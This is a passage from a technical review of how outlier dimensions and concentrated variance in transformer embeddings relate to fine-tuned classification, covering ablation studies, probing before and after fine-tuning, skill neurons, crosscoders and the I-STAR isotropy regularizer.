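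The MRPC scores show a problem with setting coordinates to zero. The damaged BERT scores about 55%, well below the 68.4% for always answering "same meaning", with large differences between runs. The most likely explanation is that the removal pushed most texts towards one answer, which in some runs was the less common one. In a linear head, setting hⱼ to zero instead of its average μⱼ removes the same information but also adds −dⱼμⱼ to every score. Outlier dimensions often have averages far from zero, so this shift can be large. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from a shifted threshold instead of missing information.

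Models can learn the tasks almost as well without these coordinates. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the same parameters before fine-tuning, the final scores were 0.7 to 2.9 points below those of the intact model. On SST-2 the drop was 1.7 points, compared with 20.8 when they removed the coordinates after fine-tuning. Some of the zeroed parameters may have grown back during training if they remained trainable.

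### What does the removal break?

Removing a coordinate from every layer changes the input to nearly every later computation, so it also harms tasks that have nothing to do with class labels. In pretrained BERT-base, Kovaleva and colleagues found that removing both outlier dimensions raised the loss on masked words from 2.30 to 4.53, while removing random pairs of dimensions raised it to 2.31. In RoBERTa, removing the outliers raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85. In one example, the damaged RoBERTa filled the gaps in a passage about the film *Ghostbusters* with nonsense and also replaced unmasked words. A model this damaged would classify reviews badly regardless of which dimensions stored the label.

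The layers where the damage is greatest also suggest that dimension 381 is used for general processing. Puccetti and colleagues found that removing it did the most harm in layers 4 to 6, whereas the classification head reads layer 12. This was true both for predicting masked words and for MNLI, a GLUE task on whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. They hypothesize that the model loses accuracy because it can no longer direct attention to special tokens.

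Removing coordinate 381 does more harm than removing 308 on four of the five tasks in the table, although 381 does not stand out much in the last layer. Zhao and colleagues measured standard deviations across tokens in the last layer of a BERT-base model and found 5.04 for coordinate 308, 0.96 for 381 and about 0.58 for a typical coordinate. The variance of 381 is thus less than three times the typical value, too low to meet the five-times rule.

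Dimension 308 has about 75 times the typical variance, but removing it from every layer lowers SST-2 accuracy by only 2.0 points. The removal includes the last layer, so accuracy should have fallen much further if the classification head relied mainly on dimension 308 and could not get the same information from other dimensions. The comparison is rough because the variances were measured across tokens rather than sentence embeddings, and in a different copy of the model.

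Pretraining also affects how much a fine-tuned model depends on its outliers. Puccetti and colleagues pretrained three versions of BERT-medium, a smaller model, from the same starting weights and fine-tuned each on the same task, MNLI. They then removed the outlier whose removal hurt each version most. Accuracy fell from 79.6% to 66.9% in the version pretrained with a separator token after every sentence, and from 79.2% to 47.4% in the version with one separator per 256 tokens. In the third version, pretrained with many common words replaced by rare ones, accuracy fell only from 76.8% to 74.4%. That version started with lower accuracy, which may account for part of its smaller loss.

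The harm also depends on the task. In an image transformer, removing two outliers lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 84.9% on a 100-class task, but only from 98.6% to 98.5% on a 10-class task. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that a model can place a few classes so far apart that removing the outliers moves few images across a class boundary.

### The claim that outliers barely matter

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *All Bark and No Bite*. They studied "rogue dimensions", the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two vectors are. Coordinate j contributes uⱼvⱼ/(‖u‖‖v‖) to the cosine of vectors u and v, so a coordinate that is large for every token can dominate the sum. In two late layers of the 2019 language model XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for at least 99% of the average similarity between random tokens.

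Timkey and van Schijndel then tested whether these coordinates also dominate the model's predictions. They set one coordinate to zero in one of the last four layers and compared the new probabilities for the predicted word, Q, with the original ones, P. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of P(w) ln(P(w)/Q(w)) over all words w, averaged over 10,000 predictions. It is zero if nothing changes. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated similarity had almost no influence on the predictions. This mismatch was milder in BERT. They also note that removing a rogue dimension often changes the predictions more than removing an ordinary one.

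These experiments differ from those on fine-tuned BERT in nearly every respect:

| | Timkey and van Schijndel | Kovaleva and colleagues, Puccetti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How they chose coordinates | Contribution to cosine similarity | Size of LayerNorm gain and bias |
| Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned on GLUE |
| Layers changed | One of the last four | All |
| Coordinates removed | One at a time | One or two together |
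| Measure | Change in predicted words | Task score |

The choice of layers explains much of the disagreement. When Kovaleva and colleagues removed BERT's two outliers from the last layer only, the loss on masked words hardly changed. Removing them from the last two layers raised it from 2.30 to 2.67, and removing them from all twelve raised it to 4.53. In XLNet, they removed two coordinates from all layers, and the loss rose from 5.2 to 8.4. These may not be the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity, but the result shows that removing coordinates from every layer can harm XLNet even when removing a single one near the output has no effect.

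Removing coordinates one at a time can also miss joint effects. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled one coordinate across the layers of a GPT-2 model with 770 million parameters, the loss rose only from 3.0 to 3.2. Disabling six increased perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) more than 300-fold. Macocco and colleagues likewise found a substantial effect in the last layer of Pythia-12B when they removed 36 outliers together.

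Rudman and colleagues cite Timkey and van Schijndel as claiming that outlier dimensions contribute little to model decisions. Timkey and van Schijndel's experiment measures word predictions in pretrained models, so it cannot show whether outlier dimensions affect class labels. A dimension with no influence on the next word could still get a large weight in a new sentiment head.

### Larger, instruction-tuned models

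Zhao and colleagues tested Flan-T5, a family of Google models with up to 11 billion parameters, trained on many tasks phrased as instructions. An encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the answer in words, so the models have no classification head. Zhao and colleagues ranked coordinates by the number of layers in which their LayerNorm gain was more than three standard deviations from the average. They then set the gains of the top 4, 20 or 100 to zero in every layer, treating the encoder and decoder separately because their outliers are at different positions. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen non-outliers.

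The table gives average accuracy on MNLI, QNLI, RTE and SST-2, without any further training on the tasks.

| Flan-T5 model | Coordinates | Full model | 4 outliers disabled | 20 outliers disabled | 100 outliers disabled | 100 non-outliers disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 512 | 66.00 | 58.87 | 49.73 | too few outliers | 60.33 |
| Base | 768 | 81.37 | 78.73 | 54.77 | too few outliers | 72.10 |
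| Large | 1,024 | 86.05 | 85.89 | 83.94 | 49.55 | 84.12 |
| XL | 2,048 | 87.00 | 84.07 | 83.27 | 50.23 | 86.98 |
| XXL | 4,096 | 88.29 | 86.90 | 86.90 | 83.37 | 87.72 |

At every model size, disabling outliers does more harm than disabling the same number of other coordinates. With 100 outliers disabled, the XL model performs at chance on MNLI, QNLI and RTE and scores 67.4% on SST-2, while the XXL model loses only 4.9 points on average. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the larger instruction-tuned models are less sensitive to their outliers. But 100 coordinates are 4.9% of the hidden state in XL and 2.4% in XXL, so disabling 200 in XXL would be a fairer comparison.

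The effect differs greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. When Zhao and colleagues disabled four outliers in Flan-T5-XXL, MNLI accuracy fell from 74.6% to 69.9%, which accounts for most of the drop in the average. SST-2 accuracy stayed at 95.9%, and with 100 outliers disabled it was 95.3%, a change smaller than the standard error of 0.7 points. GPT-2's principal outlier dimension performs best on sentiment classification, yet Flan-T5-XXL can classify sentiment without its 100 highest-ranked outliers. The ranking depends on the LayerNorm gains, so a high-variance coordinate outside the top 100 could still matter.

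T5-11B, an earlier model without the instruction training, is much more fragile. Disabling four outliers lowered its average by 14.7 points, from 66.32% to 51.63%, and its SST-2 accuracy from 87.6% to 68.2%. Disabling four non-outliers lowered the average only to 65.50%. The comparison cannot show whether instruction tuning protects a model, because T5-11B and Flan-T5-XXL also have different architectures. T5-11B has 1,024 coordinates and 128 attention heads per layer, and Flan-T5-XXL has 4,096 and 64.

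As in BERT, removing coordinates throughout the network can disrupt how the model processes the question, which would also lead to a wrong label. The random controls rule out the possibility that any small change would do this much damage, but they do not show whether the outliers carry the label or support the processing that produces it.

### A narrower test

To isolate the reading of the label, researchers could change the coordinate only at the point where the classification head receives it:

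1. Compute the coordinate's average over the training set's sentence embeddings.
2. Run each validation text through the unchanged network to get its embedding.
3. Replace this one coordinate with its average and pass the embedding to the unchanged head.
4. Record the accuracy, the loss and the proportion of labels that change.
5. Repeat with random coordinates, and with groups of accurate coordinates to look for redundancy.

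All earlier processing is unchanged, so any damage comes from the head's use of the coordinate. Replacing the coordinate with its average instead of zero avoids shifting every score by a constant. The head must stay fixed, because a retrained head could get the same information from other coordinates. The method also works for heads with an extra layer, although the simple formula for a coordinate's share does not.

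For GPT-2 on SST-2, a fall in accuracy from about 92% to near 51% would show that the classifier depends on its principal outlier dimension. If accuracy stayed near 92%, the classifier's loss would help distinguish a coordinate the head barely uses from one that contributes much of the score but can be replaced by others. Researchers could also replace the coordinate's value with its value from a review of the opposite class. If the predicted label usually flipped, that would be strong evidence that the coordinate controls the decision. With saved embeddings, these tests take only a few seconds to run.

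No one appears to have published this test for an outlier dimension in a fine-tuned text classifier. Kovaleva and colleagues ran a similar test by disabling BERT's outliers in the last layer only, but they measured the loss on masked words and replaced the outliers with zeros instead of averages.

*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports a related test on a direction. It uses the average hidden states for nine emotions to find a direction for how pleasant a text is, without any SST-2 labels. Removing this direction from the hidden states of three large language models made a separate linear classifier, trained on 2,000 unaltered examples, less accurate on SST-2 reviews. Removing random directions of matched size did not have this effect, so the classifier used the pleasantness direction. However, this direction can mix many coordinates, and the classifier was not part of a fine-tuned model.

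Removing a direction that carries task information can also leave most of that information available in other directions. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) removed a learned direction from text embeddings and measured how well classifiers could still sort the texts by level on a state-of-mind scale. For one embedding model, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.712 to 0.673. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, it fell from 0.568 to 0.499 with a linear classifier and from 0.675 to 0.623 with a small neural network.

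## Was the task information there before fine-tuning?

A coordinate that separates positive from negative reviews after fine-tuning could have gotten its class signal in three ways. It may have had a weaker version of the signal before fine-tuning, which fine-tuning then strengthened. The signal may have been elsewhere in the embedding, and fine-tuning moved it to this coordinate. Or the pretrained model may not have computed anything that separates the classes, and fine-tuning created that computation.

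Researchers can check whether the task information was there before fine-tuning by running the pretrained model on the same texts and testing the same coordinate. They also need a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on frozen hidden states, to measure how well all the coordinates together predict the task labels.

| What fine-tuning did | Coordinate alone, before | Linear probe on all coordinates, before | Coordinate alone, after |
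|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged a signal already on the coordinate | Well above chance | High | High |
| Moved a signal from elsewhere | Near chance | High | High |
| Computed something new | Near chance | Near chance | High |

A real case is likely to be a mixture. Suppose a coordinate is 65% accurate before fine-tuning and 92% after on a balanced binary task, and a linear probe on the pretrained embedding scores 86%. The coordinate already had 15 of the final 42 points above chance before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could have added up to 21 more by moving information from other coordinates. A linear classifier could not have gained the last 6 from the pretrained embedding, although the information for them might have been in an earlier layer or another token.

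The variances published by Rudman and colleagues can't replace this comparison, because rescaling a coordinate changes its variance but not its class information. Their code is public, so others could add the missing pretrained accuracies, but they would have to rescale the cut-offs first. The principal outlier dimension of pretrained RoBERTa has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so one step in the original grid of cut-offs spans more than three standard deviations.

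### How far a frozen encoder gets

A baseline from Zhang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much task information BERT has before fine-tuning. They froze the 12 encoder layers of BERT-base, trained the rest, and compared the result with full fine-tuning. The last column, which is not in their paper, is the frozen model's lead over always giving the more common answer, divided by the fully fine-tuned model's lead over the same baseline.

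| Task | More common answer | Encoder frozen | Full fine-tuning | Share of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.9 | 88.81 | 91.95 | 92% |
| QNLI | 50.5 | 81.61 | 90.77 | 77% |
| QQP | 63.2 | 84.48 | 91.07 | 76% |
| RTE | 52.7 | 56.46 | 66.93 | 26% |
| MRPC | 68.4 | 69.66 | 84.46 | 8% |

BERT could do most of what the three large tasks require without any change to its encoder, but very little of what RTE and MRPC require. RoBERTa-base shows the same split, with shares of 79%, 68% and 69% on the large tasks, 5% on RTE and nothing on MRPC.

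GPT-2's principal outlier dimension achieves almost all of the full model's lead on SST-2 and about half on MRPC, and ranking the five tasks by this share gives the same order. The dimension therefore does best on the tasks where a pretrained encoder needed the least change, as expected if fine-tuning mostly enlarged or moved existing signals. This evidence is only suggestive, because it compares two different models and because RTE and MRPC also have by far the smallest training sets.

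The baseline is not a strict linear probe, because Zhang and colleagues seem to have left the embedding layer trainable. That layer stores a vector for every token and has more than 20 million weights. Training it changes what the frozen layers receive, so the 88.81% score on SST-2 may partly reflect newly learned information. A low score is also ambiguous, because the relevant information may exist at other tokens without BERT's last layer bringing it together in the one vector that the head reads.

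### Fine-tuning with 32 numbers per layer

The main result of Zhang and colleagues concerns how little freedom fine-tuning needs. They looked for a small set of directions in the space of weights that is enough to learn a task:

1. Fine-tune the model normally and save a copy of its weights after each pass over the data, for 32 copies in all (64 for the largest task, MNLI).
2. For each encoder layer, write the 7,087,872 weights of every copy as one row of a matrix W with 32 rows.
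3. Apply singular value decomposition, which factors W into UΣVᵀ. The 32 columns of V are perpendicular directions that together span all the saved copies.
4. Return to the pretrained weights θ₀ and train again, with the layer's weights restricted to θ₀ + Vz. Training adjusts only z, a list of 32 numbers.

Results with a single z depended heavily on its starting values, so they trained 16 such lists per layer and used their average. That makes 512 trained numbers per layer, but the average is still one list of 32, so the weights can't move in any more directions than before. They trained the embedding layer and classification head as usual.

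Across eight GLUE tasks, BERT averaged 81.21 with this method and 82.13 with full fine-tuning. With 32 random directions per layer, it averaged 72.54, not far above the frozen encoder's 69.81. These averages mix accuracies with correlations. On MRPC, where the frozen encoder had learned almost nothing, BERT scored 84.31% with this method, almost the same as with full fine-tuning.

The experiment shows that fine-tuning followed a simple path, but a model could build a new computation along such a path. The experiment also doesn't establish that BERT already contained the task information and needed only 32 numbers per layer to use it, because V comes from a model that had already learned the task. For each layer, V holds about 227 million fixed numbers, and the differences between the saved copies all lie within its span.

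A second experiment avoids most of this circularity. Zhang and colleagues built a shared subspace from one saved copy per task, but left out the copy for the task they were testing. With the seven remaining directions, BERT averaged 76.47, compared with 70.82 with eight random directions and 82.48 when the task's own copy was included. On SST-2 it reached 91.06%, less than a point below full fine-tuning, although none of the other seven tasks is about sentiment. On RTE it scored 75.23%, well above the 66.93% of full fine-tuning, presumably because the subspace still included directions from MNLI, a much larger task on the same kind of question. The SST-2 result is better evidence that the ability to judge sentiment was mostly in place before fine-tuning, since directions learned from other tasks were enough to nearly match full fine-tuning.

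These are directions in weight space, not coordinates of the hidden state, and moving along just one of them can change all 768 coordinates at once. Fine-tuning only a few numbers therefore does not imply that information about the class ends up in only a few coordinates.

### The outlier weights

Zhang and colleagues noticed that the learned change to each layer, Vz, was very uneven. A few weights changed far more than the rest, which did not happen with random directions. They selected the weights whose change was at least three standard deviations from the average, about 0.3% of the encoder or some 255,000 weights, and set them to zero. As a control they zeroed equally many random weights. These are BERT's scores:

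| Task | Nothing zeroed | Random weights zeroed | Outlier weights zeroed | More common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.95 | 91.79 | 50.92 | 50.9 |
| QNLI | 90.77 | 90.41 | 49.89 | 50.5 |
| RTE | 66.93 | 64.48 | 52.71 | 52.7 |
| MRPC | 84.46 | 84.46 | 68.38 | 68.4 |
| QQP | 91.07 | 90.66 | 63.18 | 63.2 |

Without the outlier weights, BERT seems to give every text the same answer. Even its unusual QNLI score of 49.89% is consistent with this, because five runs would average that score if two always chose the more common answer and three always chose the other. Removing random weights barely lowered scores in most cases, though RoBERTa lost 7.8 points on RTE.

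Zhang and colleagues believe that the outlier weights are crucial for bringing task knowledge into the model, but the damage from zeroing them looks too severe for that explanation. Zeroing a weight removes its pretrained value as well as the change from fine-tuning. According to the paper, they zeroed the weights first and fine-tuned afterwards. If so, the result should be compared with the frozen encoder, which had no task-specific changes and still reached 88.81% on SST-2. The zeroed model couldn't beat a constant answer even after training, so it had lost something much more general than knowledge of film reviews. Resetting the outlier weights to their pretrained values instead of zero would isolate what fine-tuning added.

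The outlier weights may be linked to outlier coordinates after all. Zhang and colleagues list the locations of the ten most extreme weights in each BERT layer, 120 in total. By their counts, 40 of these are LayerNorm gains or biases, which make up only 0.04% of a layer's weights. Each gain or bias acts on exactly one coordinate of the hidden state, so zeroing the outlier weights could silence some coordinates entirely, much as Kovaleva and colleagues did deliberately. Zhang and colleagues don't report which coordinates those gains and biases belong to, so any overlap with the outlier coordinates is a guess.

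### A sentiment unit that no one trained

A single number in a network's state can encode a label without any fine-tuning. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character). Recurrent networks are an older design than the transformer. They read text in order and keep a running state, which in this network was 4,096 numbers. The training used no sentiment labels.

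Radford and colleagues then fitted a linear classifier to the final state, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero, and found that one of the 4,096 units tracked sentiment. The unit's values form two peaks, one for each class. A threshold on this unit labelled 92.30% of the IMDB film reviews correctly, while a classifier with all 4,096 units scored 92.88%. Holding the unit at a positive or negative value during text generation also made the network write reviews with that sentiment, although the negative ones sometimes contained positive sentences.

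This is almost the same result as GPT-2's on SST-2, but it came six years earlier and without fine-tuning. It shows that a model can concentrate sentiment in one number simply because sentiment helps it predict text. The training data made this unusually likely because they were all reviews, and knowing whether a reviewer is happy helps predict nearly every sentence. GPT-2 was trained on general web pages, where knowing the sentiment helps less.

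Other tasks gave weaker results. On the paraphrase data behind MRPC, a classifier using the network's representations reached 75.0%, while labelling every pair a paraphrase would score about two thirds. Sentiment is also relatively easy to detect from words alone. In the comparison by Radford and colleagues, an earlier classifier based on word sequences scored 79.4% on single sentences from film reviews, drawn from the same source as SST-2. The sentiment result is therefore little evidence about QNLI or MRPC.

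### Skill neurons

The closest transformer counterpart is *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* by Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), who studied the feed-forward networks in RoBERTa-base. The feed-forward network in each layer expands a token's vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a non-linear function and maps the result back to 768. They call each of the 3,072 numbers a neuron. A neuron adds its output to the hidden state along a fixed direction that normally mixes many coordinates, so it is not a hidden-state coordinate.

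Wang and colleagues used prompt tuning, which leaves all of the model's weights unchanged. It puts a few extra vectors in front of the text and trains only those, until the model fills a gap with the right word for the label. They recorded each neuron's activation at these extra positions. A text got label 1 if the activation was above the neuron's training average and label 0 otherwise, with the labels swapped if that worked better. On SST-2, the best neuron scored 91.6%, against 91.8% for the whole prompt-tuned model. On QNLI, it scored 86.0%, against 85.7%.

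To find out where these neurons come from, they repeated the search with two kinds of untrained prompts, random vectors and a prompt written by a person. They also tried random vectors in a RoBERTa model with random weights.

| Best neuron's accuracy | Untrained model | Random prompt | Written prompt | Tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 52.8 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 91.6 |
| IMDB | 58.0 | 76.7 | 75.1 | 92.0 |
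| QNLI | 54.3 | 69.5 | 65.2 | 86.0 |

The untrained model's low scores in the first column show that luck in picking the best of some 37,000 neurons adds only a few points. Pretraining must therefore account for most of the 78.1% on SST-2. With a written prompt, the best neuron's lead over chance was already 80% of its lead with a tuned prompt. On QNLI, the better of the two untuned prompts gave 54%.

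Wang and colleagues conclude that skill neurons most likely arise in pretraining. As evidence, they use two other methods that leave the neurons' weights fixed, one that trains small added layers and one that trains only the model's bias terms. Adding noise to the skill neurons found by prompt tuning harmed these models more than adding noise to random neurons. The conclusion seems right for neurons whose weights never changed, but it applies less clearly to fine-tuned coordinates. Wang and colleagues searched for the best neuron again with each prompt, so the neuron at 78.1% may not be the one that later reached 91.6%. Full fine-tuning also changes the weights themselves, so it can create neurons that prompt tuning could not.

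The rise from 83.3% to 91.6% also shows that improvement doesn't require changing the weights. Changing the prompt was enough to produce a much better neuron.

### Probing before and after full fine-tuning

In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) compared embeddings before and after full fine-tuning in five versions of BERT with 4 to 110 million parameters. Their most relevant task is TREC-50, which sorts questions into 50 types. For this task, they used the first token's hidden state as the sentence embedding and trained the same kind of classifier on the original and the fine-tuned embeddings. Its accuracy rose from 68.12% to 84.04% in the smallest model, but only from 85.24% to 90.36% in BERT-base. So larger models had more of the information before fine-tuning.

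The probes were two-layer networks, which can combine coordinates non-linearly and do part of the computation themselves. A linear probe might therefore score lower than 85.24%, and these scores may not reflect all the changes that fine-tuning made to the embedding.

They also measured the shape of the embeddings by grouping training examples with the same label into clusters that do not overlap. In BERT-base, on four tasks about the grammar and meaning of words, the labels were already linearly separable before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning pushed them further apart. On one task, labelling the function of prepositions, all 40 labels moved away from their nearest neighbours. The pattern of distances between labels stayed similar to the original, with a correlation above 0.5 even in the higher layers. These results are more consistent with fine-tuning enlarging an existing signal than creating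 a new one. However, they describe the embedding as a whole, and a signal could grow while moving from many coordinates onto a few.

The effect also depended on the task. Fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging, which treats all prepositions alike, lowered accuracy on preposition functions from 87.75% to 83.24%. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) similarly found in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* that fine-tuning on parsing changed most of BERT, whereas fine-tuning on MNLI mainly changed the top layers. They found weaker changes on sentences from outside the training domain.

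*Less is More* (2025) reports an even sharper contrast in RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned to fill in masked words in dialogues. It estimates the number of directions in which the hidden states around each token vary. After fine-tuning, that number fell clearly on held-out dialogues from the same collection but hardly changed on Wikipedia or Reddit text. Tests that compare a coordinate before and after fine-tuning should therefore use texts from the task.

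### When fine-tuning reuses an ability

Nobody knows exactly which abilities a real model learns in pretraining. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by choosing which abilities to train into a model. They trained a small transformer to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. In one version, almost all the training examples involved counting the letter a, and only one in a thousand involved counting b. They then fine-tuned the model to count b, using strings that often contained exactly one more b than a.

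The result of fine-tuning depended largely on what the model could already do. The model that had rarely practised on b did well only on strings with this regularity. It had kept its ability to count a and learned to adjust the answer. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of its accuracy at counting a, and probes could still read the number of a's from its hidden states. Jain and colleagues call the small added part a "wrapper". A model that had practised more on b during pretraining learned to count b with or without the regularity, as long as some of the fine-tuning strings lacked it.

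In a more realistic test, they taught models to write children's stories and then fine-tuned them to leave out plot twists. After thirty steps of training them to include twists again, 44% to 88% of the stories contained twists, depending on the method, compared with 31% for a control model that had never seen twists. Some of the fine-tuned models had never fully stopped writing twists, which complicates the comparison, but probes could still detect twists from the models' internal activations.

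*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for language models fine-tuned on mathematics. It finds that the models use largely the same circuit, a connected set of model components, to keep track of entities in a text before and after fine-tuning. The main improvement is that the fine-tuned models better handle information about the correct entity's position. When researchers ran only the original model's circuit inside the fine-tuned models, it outperformed the full original model.

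These studies make it likely that fine-tuning often reuses information the pretrained model already has. However, none of them tracks how a class signal reaches a particular coordinate, and most tested abilities that the model had demonstrably learned in pretraining. The frozen encoder failed on MRPC, so the information a task needs may not always be present before fine-tuning.

### Telling new features from strengthened ones

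Since 2024, researchers have been able to compare a model with its fine-tuned version more directly by using a crosscoder. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary of features from both models' hidden states and describes each hidden state as a sum of a few features. Each feature has a separate direction in each model. A feature counts as new if its direction in the original model has almost no length, and as shared if both directions have substantial length.

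In principle this separates all three possibilities. An enlarged class signal would be a shared feature whose vector keeps its direction but grows longer after fine-tuning. A moved signal would have a vector of substantial length in both models, but pointing in different directions. A newly computed signal would have a vector with almost no length in the original model.

Crosscoders are not yet reliable enough to show whether the task information was there before fine-tuning. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) notes that there is no conclusive evidence yet for the common view that fine-tuning mainly repurposes existing abilities. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a growing body of work in favour of that view, but finds that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to detect the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning makes.

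Crosscoders also tend to count too many features as shared. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared two models with different architectures and found many "shared" features whose directions in the two models were unrelated, and in some cases opposite. In that comparison the mismatch indicated an error, but a signal would look much the same if fine-tuning had moved it to a different direction. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) counters the bias by reserving part of the dictionary for features that belong to only one model. This should help identify new features, but it doesn't help distinguish a moved signal from a false match.

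None of these studies examines a model fine-tuned as a classifier. Because a classifier's labels are known, researchers can make a simpler comparison. They can subtract one class's average embedding from the other's, before and after fine-tuning, and compare the two difference vectors. If the vectors point the same way and the fine-tuned one is longer, fine-tuning enlarged the signal. If they point in different directions, the linear probe on the pretrained embedding can show whether the information was already available.

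## Does more or less concentrated variance improve fine-tuned models?

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning shows how training normally changes its embeddings. To find out whether concentrated variance helps, researchers have to change the concentration during training and measure the effect on scores. Different groups have reported improvements from increasing it and from decreasing it.

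### How I-STAR changes isotropy

Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, introduced I-STAR, an extra term in the training loss that raises or lowers isotropy. It relies on a measure called IsoScore*, which they compute as follows:

1. Take a set of hidden states with d coordinates and compute their covariance matrix, which has each coordinate's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates elsewhere.
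2. Find the matrix's eigenvalues v₁, …, v_d. These are the variances along d perpendicular directions, starting with the direction in which the hidden states vary most.
3. Rescale the list of eigenvalues to length √d and measure its distance from a list of d ones, which represents equal variance in every direction.
4. Convert this distance to a score between 0 (all variance along one direction) and 1 (perfect isotropy).

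The last two steps simplify to a short formula, which is not in the paper:

P = (v₁ + … + v_d)² / (v₁² + … + v_d²)

IsoScore* = (P − 1) / (d − 1)

P is the effective number of directions that carry the variance. If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, P equals k. One dominant direction is enough to bring the score close to zero. For example, if one of 768 directions holds half the variance and the others share the rest equally, P is about 4 and the score is 0.004.

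Small batches make the score too low, because a few hundred vectors can't span 768 dimensions. By the formula above, 100 vectors drawn from a perfectly isotropic distribution would score about 0.11 instead of 1. Rudman and Eickhoff correct this with shrinkage, which replaces the batch's covariance matrix with (1 − ζ) times that matrix plus ζ times a reference matrix. They compute the reference matrix from 250,000 token vectors and recompute it after each pass over the data. Without shrinkage (ζ = 0), performance on RTE was lower than with the best ζ by 6.19% for BERT, 3.85% for ALBERT and 0.76% for DistilBERT.

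The full loss is the cross-entropy plus λ(1 − IsoScore*). Raising isotropy lowers the loss when λ is positive and increases it when λ is negative. At λ = −1, for example, a drop in IsoScore* from 0.10 to 0.05 changes the extra term from −0.90 to −0.95.

IsoScore* does not depend on the choice of axes, because rotating the coordinates leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 9 and 1. After a 45-degree rotation, both have a variance of 5 and neither stands out, but IsoScore* is 0.22 before and after. I-STAR therefore changes how concentrated the variance is across directions, and does not distinguish an outlier dimension from an equally dominant direction that mixes hundreds of coordinates.

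### Results for three encoders

Rudman and Eickhoff fine-tuned ALBERT, BERT and DistilBERT on nine tasks: the five binary GLUE tasks, CoLA, STS-B (rating how similar two sentences are), SST-5 (sorting film reviews into five grades) and SQuAD (finding the answer to a question in a passage). Each cell shows ordinary fine-tuning first and I-STAR second, with the standard deviation over five seeds. The scores are correlations for CoLA and STS-B, F1 for SQuAD and accuracies for the rest, all multiplied by 100. Every I-STAR score comes from a negative λ.

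| Task | ALBERT | BERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.08 ± 0.24 / 93.08 ± 0.32 | 92.40 ± 0.41 / 92.65 ± 0.18 | 91.36 ± 0.15 / 91.42 ± 0.11 |
| QNLI | 90.28 ± 0.42 / 91.41 ± 0.43 | 89.49 ± 0.30 / 89.51 ± 0.69 | 87.40 ± 0.34 / 86.25 ± 0.32 |
| RTE | 71.34 ± 0.81 / 72.56 ± 1.29 | 62.24 ± 0.48 / 62.53 ± 0.70 | 56.82 ± 0.67 / 58.05 ± 0.95 |
| MRPC | 86.96 ± 0.32 / 87.84 ± 0.43 | 86.51 ± 0.21 / 86.76 ± 0.57 | 83.68 ± 0.41 / 84.17 ± 0.35 |
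| QQP | 89.98 ± 0.06 / 89.97 ± 0.06 | 90.44 ± 0.11 / 90.36 ± 0.05 | 89.57 ± 0.74 / 89.67 ± 0.08 |
| CoLA | 54.56 ± 0.93 / 55.22 ± 1.61 | 59.22 ± 0.63 / 59.60 ± 0.25 | 50.16 ± 0.59 / 50.03 ± 0.93 |
| STS-B | 89.07 ± 0.20 / 88.91 ± 0.23 | 86.15 ± 0.20 / 86.44 ± 0.16 | 84.75 ± 0.26 / 85.28 ± 0.11 |
| SST-5 | 54.23 ± 0.30 / 55.02 ± 0.46 | 50.00 ± 0.28 / 50.64 ± 0.34 | 49.48 ± 0.28 / 50.13 ± 0.23 |
| SQuAD | 90.32 ± 0.13 / 90.33 ± 0.09 | 87.02 ± 0.11 / 87.76 ± 0.11 | 83.23 ± 0.18 / 83.69 ± 0.36 |

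I-STAR scored higher in 21 of the 27 comparisons, lower in five and the same in one. The average gain is 0.35 points. Many differences are small enough to be seed noise, such as BERT's gain of 0.25 points on SST-2, which has a standard error of about 0.20. Eleven gains are more than twice their standard error, including 1.13 points for ALBERT on QNLI and 0.74 for BERT on SQuAD. One loss, DistilBERT's 1.15 points on QNLI, is also more than twice its standard error. SST-5 is the only task on which all three models clearly improved.

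I-STAR also received more tuning. Rudman and Eickhoff tuned batch size, learning rate and number of training passes for every model, but for I-STAR they also searched six values of λ and four of ζ, up to 24 extra combinations. If they chose among these on the same validation data they used for the final scores, part of I-STAR's gain comes from having more chances to score well by luck.

The best value of λ was negative in all 27 cases, which would be extremely unlikely if raising isotropy worked as well as lowering it. However, the search tried only −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5, leaving out zero, which is ordinary fine-tuning. In 19 cases the best value was −1, the mildest negative option. The experiment is therefore good evidence that raising isotropy in this way hurts these encoders, but weaker evidence that lowering it below its usual level helps.

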